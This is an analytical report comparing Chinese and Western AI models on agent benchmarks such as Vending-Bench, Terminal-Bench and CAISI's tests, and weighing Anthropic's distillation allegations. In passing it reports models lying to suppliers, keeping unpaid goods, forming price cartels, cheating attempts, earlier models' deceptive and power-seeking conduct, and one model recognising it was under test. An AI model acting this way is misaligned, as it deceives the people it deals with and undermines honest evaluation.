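It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, often left the machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Andon Labs associates these mistakes with much weaker models.

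The reasoning setting was part of the cause. Opus 4.8 did much better at "High" effort than at "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. At Max it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, and the harness had to compress its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs hypothesizes that the model reasoned so much that it kept losing the record of what it had done, which is plausible given how little history fits in the context window. Testing every model at maximum effort is normally the fairest way to show what each can do, but it understated what Opus 4.8 can do.

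Anthropic's training decisions probably explain much of the rest. Opus 4.7's training included a component on running a business and standing up to hostile agents. Anthropic left it out for Opus 4.8 because it had encouraged misbehaviour, and a model without that training would be expected to fall for scams. Andon Labs found none of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.8 still took part in price-fixing.

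None of this lowered the Western line, because Opus 4.7 kept the record. But a laboratory can evidently change its score by thousands of dollars if it adds or removes training aimed at this kind of work. Adding such training could therefore produce a rise on the chart that looks like any other progress.

Profits made dishonestly also count toward the score. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its old distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. A high score doesn't require dishonesty, since GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the three and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Still, two models of equal business ability can end the year with different balances if only one is willing to cheat.

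### The autumn standings

Andon Labs' leaderboard of 23 September listed 63 models. The top ten had two Chinese models, both from Z.ai.

| Rank | Model | Mean final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| 5 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | $8,314 ± $1,084 |
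| 7 | GLM-5.3 | $8,164 ± $787 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± $1,367 |
| 9 | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± $1,346 |
| 10 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 ± $373 |

A day later, Andon Labs added GPT-6 Sol at $14,428, Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and Opus 5.5 at $9,235, this time from six runs each. These results moved GLM-5.2 down to ninth. Cost helps explain why there are so few runs. One simulated year costs $810 in API fees with GPT-6 Astra and $476 with Opus 5.5, but only $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

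The same post fits a line to xAI's Grok models alone. Their best score started near zero (Grok 4.3 finished with $35) and rose by $929 a month, not far below the Chinese slope of $1,047, although xAI is an American company. Groups that start near the bottom may climb quickly at first on this test, whatever country they are in. The Western line has no such early climb in 2026 because the leading Western models already scored well above that level.

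*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, shows a new leader by mid-November: Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with $16,484. GPT-6 Astra is second with an unchanged $15,515. A Chinese model would need almost twice GLM-5.2's score to match Carbon. If the September scores still stood, GLM-5.2 had fallen to sixteenth or lower. But several models had joined the upper part of the table since September, and one of them may have set a new Chinese record.

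Claude Fable 5.2, released six days before the post, was twelfth with $9,628. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had earned $5,422, less than GLM-5.1 earned in the spring. Fable 5.2 identified the task as a test and recalled details of the paper about it, including that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how sharply sales fall when the price rises). This doesn't seem to have improved its result. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible test questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods. According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of the poor result.

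### The Arena is a different test

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine. They can undercut one another's prices, and they can trade or collude by email. Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance, which depends on its opponents, so an Arena result doesn't belong on a chart of Vending-Bench 2 scores.

The three models from Andon Labs' September post took both tests:

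| Model | Vending-Bench 2 | Arena, mean of four games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three models earned less when they had competitors. Earnings fell 27% for GPT-6 Sol, 25% for Grok 4.7 and 12% for Opus 5.5, and the smaller drop put Opus 5.5 narrowly ahead of Grok 4.7. The drops would have been different against other opponents. For example, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, and a rival that goes along with a cartel may earn more than it would in a price war without being any better at business.

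News reports can mix up the two tests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers an Arena contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and gives Opus 5's average balance as $11,182. That is exactly Opus 5's single-player score on Andon Labs' leaderboard, so the figure almost certainly comes from there. Comparing it with Kimi K3's Arena balance would mean comparing a model that had no competitors with one that had two.

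## What agent benchmarks showed from 2025 to late 2026

On Vending-Bench 2, GLM-5.2 was about two months behind the first Western model with a higher score. On other tests from 2025 and 2026, the best Chinese models ranged from slightly ahead of the Western frontier to more than six months behind it. These other tests covered both agent tasks and general capability.

### METR's measurements in 2025

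In June 2025, METR evaluated four DeepSeek models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Every model attempted each of 131 software and AI research tasks eight times, using the same harness with slight changes for each model. METR concluded that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024.

METR's data also show how the lag developed before that. The table lists each model that set a Chinese record and how much earlier the first Western model with a longer time horizon came out.

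| Chinese model | Release | Time horizon | First Western model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 2 minutes | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14.8 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 5 minutes | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 18.2 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 18 minutes | o1-preview (September 2024) | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 27 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version (October 2024) | 3.0 months |
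| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 31 minutes | o1 (December 2024) | 5.7 months |

Nearly all the catching up happened in the last months of 2024. The lag had almost doubled by May 2025, because DeepSeek's update to R1 added only four minutes to its time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 92 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the updated R1 had a slightly shorter horizon than the original (3.8 minutes against 4.3).

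These lags are rough estimates. METR's interval for the updated R1's horizon runs from 13 to 64 minutes, which would put its lag anywhere from six weeks to eleven months if the Western horizons were exact. The real uncertainty is smaller because every model faced largely the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower all their scores.

METR may also have underestimated the Chinese models. It spent about one working day trying to improve each model's performance, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and it accessed all six through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' servers. Qwen2.5-72B would probably have benefited from a larger token budget, but its connection was too unreliable for METR to give it one. Cheating had little effect on the results. The updated R1 had the most confirmed attempts to cheat of the six models, with 15, and none of those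 attempts would have earned full marks.

From July 2025 to early May 2026, METR added only one Chinese model to its chart, Kimi K2 Thinking. METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, and in April louismegatron found no Chinese model in the new data (*louismegatron's Shortform*). METR's log up to May has no time horizon for GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, three of the main Chinese releases of the spring. The extra work of testing open-weight models may explain these omissions, because METR has to find a host that runs them correctly and keeps no record of METR's private tasks.

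### The lag on general indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers far more Chinese models, but it measures general capability and only partly tests agents. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The 14 months match the time between the release of GPT-4 and the release of the first Chinese model to beat it. This suggests that Epoch AI measures how long each American record lasted before a Chinese model passed it. An average of these times leaves out records that no Chinese model has passed. At the end of 2025, these included o3's record from April, which was still 1.5 points above the score of Qwen3-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model.

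Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Four months seems short given its own scores. Kimi K2.5 was released 5.7 months after the first closed model that scored higher, and Kimi K2.6 was released 5.0 months after. Epoch AI may count a nearly equal score as a match, which would be reasonable when the scores have margins of error of several points.

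Moonshot AI's releases allow a more consistent comparison because the same rule can be applied to each on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lags below are in months, counted from the first Western model with a higher score.

| Model | Release | Lag on the ECI | Lag on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 5.7 | – |
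| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 5.0 | at least 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

K2 Thinking's lag on the Intelligence Index is based on Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models*, which reports that the model scored 67, behind only GPT-5. It also came second to GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis' agentic measure, with 93% on τ²-Bench Telecom, a customer service test. On the ECI, however, o3 had already passed K2 Thinking's level in April. K2.6 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index against 60 for GPT-5.5, according to *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. It also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then two months old.

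Moonshot's lag at launch shrank with each release on both indexes. That trend is better evidence of catching up than any single figure. However, the 90% interval for K2.6's ECI runs from 148 to 159, which includes both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and K3's ECI is a preliminary estimate by scaling01. The lags were also all measured at launch, when Moonshot was closest to the frontier.

### Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests

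Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out a week apart in July 2026. Several testers ran both models on agent benchmarks, so comparing their results shows how much the gap depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot's figures | 88.3% | 88.8% | Sol by 0.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, both in one harness | 80.9% | 85.8% | Sol by 4.9 points |
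| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.6% | 39.9% | Sol by 27.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | under 10% | 22.4% | Sol by more than 12 points |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,668 | 1,743 | Sol by 75 Elo points |
| AA-Briefcase | 1,543 | 1,501 | K3 by 42 Elo points |

Sol and K3 are level on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Moonshot AI's figures. The second row comes from the *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard* by Vals AI, which ran both models in Terminus 2. Its percentages correspond to 229 successes for Sol and 216 for K3 in 267 runs each (three runs on each of the 89 tasks). Chance could explain much of this 13-success difference.

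Version 2.1 is also a weak test of long-horizon work. In Vals AI's runs, Sol took an average of six minutes per task and K3 took ten.

The Terminal-Bench team built version 3.0 because many of the old tasks had become too easy and the leading models' scores had bunched together. The new version had 74 harder tasks in seven domains, some of them outside coding. Sol came first with 34.4%, close to its later score on version 4.0. The only Chinese model in the launch results, GLM-5.2, came last of eight with 5.1%. It ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, which may not be its best harness, but the harness is unlikely to account for the 29-point gap with Sol.

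For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks from version 3.0 and removed eight, including two that models refused to do and two whose solutions had become public. The team also gave every task the same eight-hour limit. With that limit, frontier models rarely or never ran out of time, so K3's low score is probably not due to its slow servers. Two Western companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one Chinese company, Z.ai, helped pay for the leaderboard runs.

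Results on the science version were similar. Each model attempted 70 research tasks three times, and the Terminal-Bench team reports that Claude Opus 5 came first with 30.0%. K3 scored below 10% and solved fewer than half as many tasks as Sol. Two American models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.6, also scored below 10%, so K3's result was not unusual for a model just below the frontier.

### How a nearly solved test hides a gap

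Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Two models easily solve 80 of them and fail another 10 because the tasks are faulty. On the remaining 10, the stronger model solves eight and the weaker one four. Their scores are 88% and 84%, even though the stronger model solves twice as many of the last 10 tasks. If the test's makers replace the other 90 tasks with ones like these 10, the scores become 80% and 40%.

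The gap between two American models also widened when Terminal-Bench changed. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0.

The odds of success show, however, that the compression of scores near 100% only partly explains the wider gap between K3 and Sol. Fable 5's odds of solving a task were 1.4 times those of Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 and 1.9 times on version 3.0, a modest increase. In Vals AI's runs of version 2.1, Sol's odds were also 1.4 times K3's, but on version 4.0 they were 4.6 times K3's.

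K3 was therefore much weaker on the new tasks than its score on the old ones suggested, even allowing for the ceiling. It may have been worse at harder work in general, or its training may have suited the older tasks particularly well. Either way, the 0.5-point gap in Moonshot's launch figures was very little evidence of how the two models compared on difficult command-line work.

### Office work

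K3 did better on office work. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis gave it a rating of 1,668 in July, 478 points higher than K2.6. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives Sol's rating as 1,743. That is 75 points above K3, so Sol should win about 61% of their comparisons. Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points, for an expected win rate of 63%.

On AA-Briefcase, agents produce files such as spreadsheets and presentations from large collections of source files. Moonshot AI's K3 ranked second, ahead of Sol and behind Fable 5, which scored 1,574. K3 satisfied 51% of the checklist items, compared with 42% for Sol and 56% for Fable 5. Its presentation was weaker than Sol's, and each task took an average of 56 minutes and cost $10.57. K3 also ranked first on AutomationBench-AA, a business software test.

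The order of the two models therefore depends on the type of work. A chart based on AA-Briefcase would have shown a Chinese model passing OpenAI's best in July, but one based on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would have put it far behind. FrontierSWE could help settle the order for long software projects, but Amazon's comparison on that test covers only open-weight models, so it doesn't measure the gap between Chinese and Western models.

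### Percentage gaps in the press

News reports tend to summarize the gap between Chinese and Western models as a single percentage, such as Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May.

The percentage gap between two models' scores depends heavily on how hard the benchmarks are. If the leader scores 90%, a model whose score is 6% lower gets 84.6%. That model fails 15.4% of the tasks, about one and a half times the leader's 10%. The same two models could be 50% apart on harder benchmarks.

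GLM-5.2, the newest leading Chinese model in June, trailed Western models by widely varying margins. It scored 15% below Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index (51 against 60), 24% below Claude Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2, and 85% below Sol on Terminal-Bench 3.0, although Sol came out in July.

The gap's fall from 9% to 6% in a month is equally hard to interpret. With the leader at 90%, the trailing model would need to gain only 2.7 percentage points, which a single release or a small change in the set of benchmarks could produce.

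### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed the widest of these gaps in three months. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model, released on 23 October, as a version of K3 with further training. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis' own test, up from 12.6% for K3. That was the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded, according to *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (凤凰网, 2026). In Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%).

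Terminal-Bench accounted for about half of K3.1 Pro's 11-point gain over K3 on the Intelligence Index. The test made up 10% of the index, so a rise of 54 points on it added 5.4 points to the total.

Such a large jump from further training of the same model suggests that Moonshot focused on this kind of task. The gain did not extend to every kind of task. On a test of coding judgement listed on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, compared with 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

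In October, K3.1 Pro came third on GDPval-AA with 1,846, behind Opus 5.5 with 1,866 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. A 20-point deficit means Opus 5.5 should win about 53% of their comparisons. In July, K3 had been 92 points behind the leader. The ratings themselves can't be compared across the two dates. 凤凰网 reports that K3.1 Pro scored 312 points higher than K3, which puts K3 at 1,534 in October, 134 points lower than in July.

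K3.1 Pro was fourth on the Intelligence Index at launch with 55 points. Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full had 56. K3.1 Pro therefore trailed the leader by three points, or about 5% of the leader's score. The headline of Le Fil IA's *Kimi 3.1 Pro (104B actifs, 2,8T au total)* (2026) puts the gap between open and closed models at one month. That fits the index, since Opus 5.5 was already available by 24 September, when Andon Labs published its results for the model.

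Four days later, the gap became 12 points when version 5 of the index replaced version 4.3. Raschka records that the new version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for the current edition. They no longer include GDPval-AA, on which K3.1 Pro had nearly matched the leader. The additions include Terminal-Bench-Science, on which K3 had done poorly, and the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. Artificial Analysis also switched to harder versions of its physics test and of Humanity's Last Exam.

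As with the earlier change of version, the wider gap reflects different tests rather than any change in the models.

### The standings in November and December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Intelligence Index, and GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place on 17 November. EconoTimes reports that by 4 December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points. It lagged by 93 days on the Progress Index.

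The 11-to-12-point gap describes the distance to the current frontier better than October's three-point gap, because it comes from harder tests and includes the November models.

An American model also leads a new agent benchmark. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent American and Chinese models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a buyer who needs software written might do better with a lower-ranked model.

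The table lists the estimates by date. Lags in months are measured from the first Western model with a higher score, except where the entry is an average. "Mixed" means the score combines agent tasks with other kinds of tests.

| Date | Measure | Type | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | METR time horizon | Agent | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5.7 months |
| November 2025 | Intelligence Index | Mixed | Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.0 months |
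| November 2025 | ECI | General | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.7 months |
| 2023 to 2025 | ECI, US–China average | General | Successive leaders | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| From January 2026 | ECI, open–closed average | General | Leading open-weight models, mostly Chinese | 4 months, 8 points |
| April 2026 | Intelligence Index | Mixed | Kimi K2.6 | At least 2.0 months, 6 points |
| April 2026 | ECI | General | Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 months |
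| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, top benchmarks | Mixed | Leading models | 6% |
| June 2026 | Vending-Bench 2 | Agent | GLM-5.2 | 1.9 months, $2,623 |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Index | Mixed | Kimi K3 | 1.2 months, 3 points |
| July 2026 | ECI | General | Kimi K3 | 4.4 months |
| July 2026 | GDPval-AA v2 | Agent | Kimi K3 | 92 Elo points |
| July 2026 | AA-Briefcase | Agent | Kimi K3 | 31 Elo points |
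| September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agent | Kimi K3 | 27 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol |
| October 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agent | Kimi K3.1 Pro | None, highest score on record |
| October 2026 | GDPval-AA | Agent | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 20 Elo points |
| October 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | Mixed | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 1 month, 3 points |
| December 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 5 | Mixed | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 to 12 points |
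| December 2026 | Progress Index | Mixed | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

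## Whether the scores reflect general ability

Kimi K3.1 Pro's record on Terminal-Bench 4.0 did not extend to coding judgement. A laboratory can raise a score by training for a particular kind of test or on a rival's answers, without an equal gain in general ability. A gap can also look small because the leading laboratory hasn't released its best model.

### Public and private tests

The tasks in a public benchmark are available to developers. Developers may train on these tasks by accident, because copies circulate online, or write similar tasks and keep whatever training raises the score. Either way, the score rises by more than the model's ability on unfamiliar work. This can happen at American laboratories too, so it narrows the gap in scores only if it happens more at Chinese ones.

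The forum study that uses score thresholds as milestones offers a way to check whether the scores reflect general ability. It compares open and closed models on eight private and nine public benchmarks, most with a threshold at every 5 percentage points. For each threshold, it measures the time from when the first closed model passes it to when the first open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The study has about 110 such gaps.

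In the spring of 2026, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The gap had been growing on both since R1 came out. Counting only Chinese open models barely changes the gap after July 2024. The study suggests that developers of open models may filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, train for the tests, or both.

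Other factors could also lengthen the private gap. People who run private tests often use third-party hosts that promise not to keep the tasks, and a bad host lowers an open model's score. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private material. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and testers have sent ARC-AGI reasoning tasks through closed developers' APIs. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks are private, so the private gap may partly reflect weaker reasoning.

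Readers of the study objected to its thin coverage. One noted that METR last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, and asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2. An author replied that K2.5 had matched a closed-model record that was ten months old, but was itself less far behind the frontier. Under the study's rules, one release can produce several gap measurements. A score of 40% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, for example, would count as a gap of about five months to some closed models and eight or nine months to others.

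The results depend on which open models the testers skip, since the next one they test can seem to close a gap that an untested model had already closed. The study leaves out such cases. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements about which cases to leave out, and the authors overruled some of them. The finding that open models do worse on private tests is believable, but these problems could explain a good part of the four-month difference.

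Another way to check whether models were trained for a test is to compare their scores on old and new editions of it. In late 2025, gleech did this with the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025, but the Chinese models' scores fell by an average of 21% and the Western models' by 10%. However, a difference that large between the two groups would arise by chance about 9% of the time. A second tester's data showed a smaller difference (19% against 16%), and a third's showed almost none. This evidence is weak, and all of it concerns models that are now more than a year old.

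Lambert, who covers open models in his newsletter Interconnects, argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that Chinese laboratories focus only slightly more on benchmarks than American ones. He also finds closed models more robust than open models with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't capture well.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

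| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
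| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On six of the nine benchmarks, DeepSeek's model came within seven points of GPT-5.5, and on four of them it beat Opus 4.6. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the other three. Two of those, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are the ones CAISI describes as held out from developers. In PortBench, an agent rewrites command-line programs in another programming language.

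The contrast is partly due to some tests being nearly solved, since the mathematics scores are all above 90%. But DeepSeek was close to GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified, where scores could still improve.

CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of the ECI's statistical model, which gives each task its own difficulty but all tasks the same slope. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 Elo, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On this scale, a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek's model multiplies them by roughly 13. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI's eight-month gap is measured from the release of GPT-5, which performed about as well as DeepSeek's model.

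CAISI gives each subject equal weight, however many benchmarks it has. Of these nine benchmarks, the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only one in their subject, and PortBench is one of two in its subject. These three, on which DeepSeek did worst, therefore carry half the weight. A suite with more science and less hacking would probably have given a shorter lag. However, CAISI committed to its suite before it had the results, so it could not have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

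People often object that nobody outside CAISI can check its unpublished tests, which is a fair complaint about PortBench, and CAISI belongs to a US government that is competing with China. gleech thought an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek "had a bone to pick", though its direction was probably right. However, ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the independent ARC Prize Foundation and shows much the same gap. One reader of the forum study noted that the foundation's official scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are higher than CAISI's. CAISI averages the tasks differently, but it evidently did not inflate the American scores.

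CAISI also ran the model on rented GPUs with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA Diamond score. That check would catch most errors in serving the model, but not a fault in tool calling, because GPQA Diamond doesn't use tools.

DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap is shorter. Its technical report, as quoted by Willison, places V4 Pro slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks, and three to six months behind the frontier. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* repeats that estimate but adds that the gap "feels further". CAISI reads DeepSeek's published scores as putting V4 Pro level with American models only two months old.

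A company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, so three months is a sensible lower limit. DeepSeek's range also refers to reasoning benchmarks, while PortBench and the hacking test, two of the three tests where CAISI found wide gaps, are agent tests. For agent work, a lag of six to eight months in April is easier to defend than a lag of three months.

### What Anthropic alleges about distillation

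Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original technique, the weaker model learns to match the probabilities that the stronger one gives to each possible next word. APIs don't provide enough information for that, so today the term usually means collecting a model's written answers and training on them. Laboratories routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

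In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger numbers.

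| Laboratory | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | February |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not given | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | February |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | April to June | June |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | September |
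| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

US officials have made similar accusations. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5. In September the National Security Agency issued an advisory, and American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026).

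Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in how people explain Chinese progress. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, responds to the June accusation. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. SenseTime was one of the seven laboratories Anthropic named in September.

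Copying also happens in the other direction. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early training of its Inkling model. Kimi K2.5's licence allows this, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using GPT and Claude this way.

One of the September allegations, made by Anthropic, is that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and DeepSeek allegedly targeted users of coding harnesses such as Claude Code. If a benchmark tester's requests were among those passed to Claude, the Chinese model's score would partly reflect Claude's ability. Anthropic does not allege that this happened in any benchmark run, and testers can rule it out by running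 the weights themselves, as CAISI did.

### How much distillation helps

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* uses the February figures and suggests that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely matter to a large model. Moonshot's and MiniMax's together would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The open model Olmo 3 was trained on about 20 billion tokens of example answers, so that many could help substantially. On the same assumption, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But a laboratory would discard many of them, and answers from a strong model sometimes make the model trained on them worse.

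Small experiments show that distillation can work very well on a narrow skill. *PassNet* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code that makes AI programs run faster, using 3,899 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Qwen model's score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, which closed about 86% of the gap to frontier models, which scored 0.410.

The gains can be much smaller on harder material. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on worked solutions from three commercial models. The model scored between 52% and 55% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 3% when trained only on questions and final answers. On the harder MATH problems, the worked solutions raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Both experiments trained models far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

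Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it does not say how large the uplift was. In February it had claimed that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

Independent writers mostly think the effect is smaller. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a frontier model's answers give a reasoning model a good start but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, explains why the help may be limited. Copied answers help most early in training, when a model learns to imitate examples. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever worked. Another model's answers can't replace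 those attempts, and this later stage now accounts for more of the final performance.

Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3's training, since it was released only 37 days before K3. That is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's accusation. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mainly concerns the older Opus models, which had been available for longer.

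The pattern of K3's scores has also been used as evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 76% for the leading American models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that work. This may explain the low score, but K3 also did badly on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers many tasks unrelated to hacking. A general weakness on hard tasks would explain both results.

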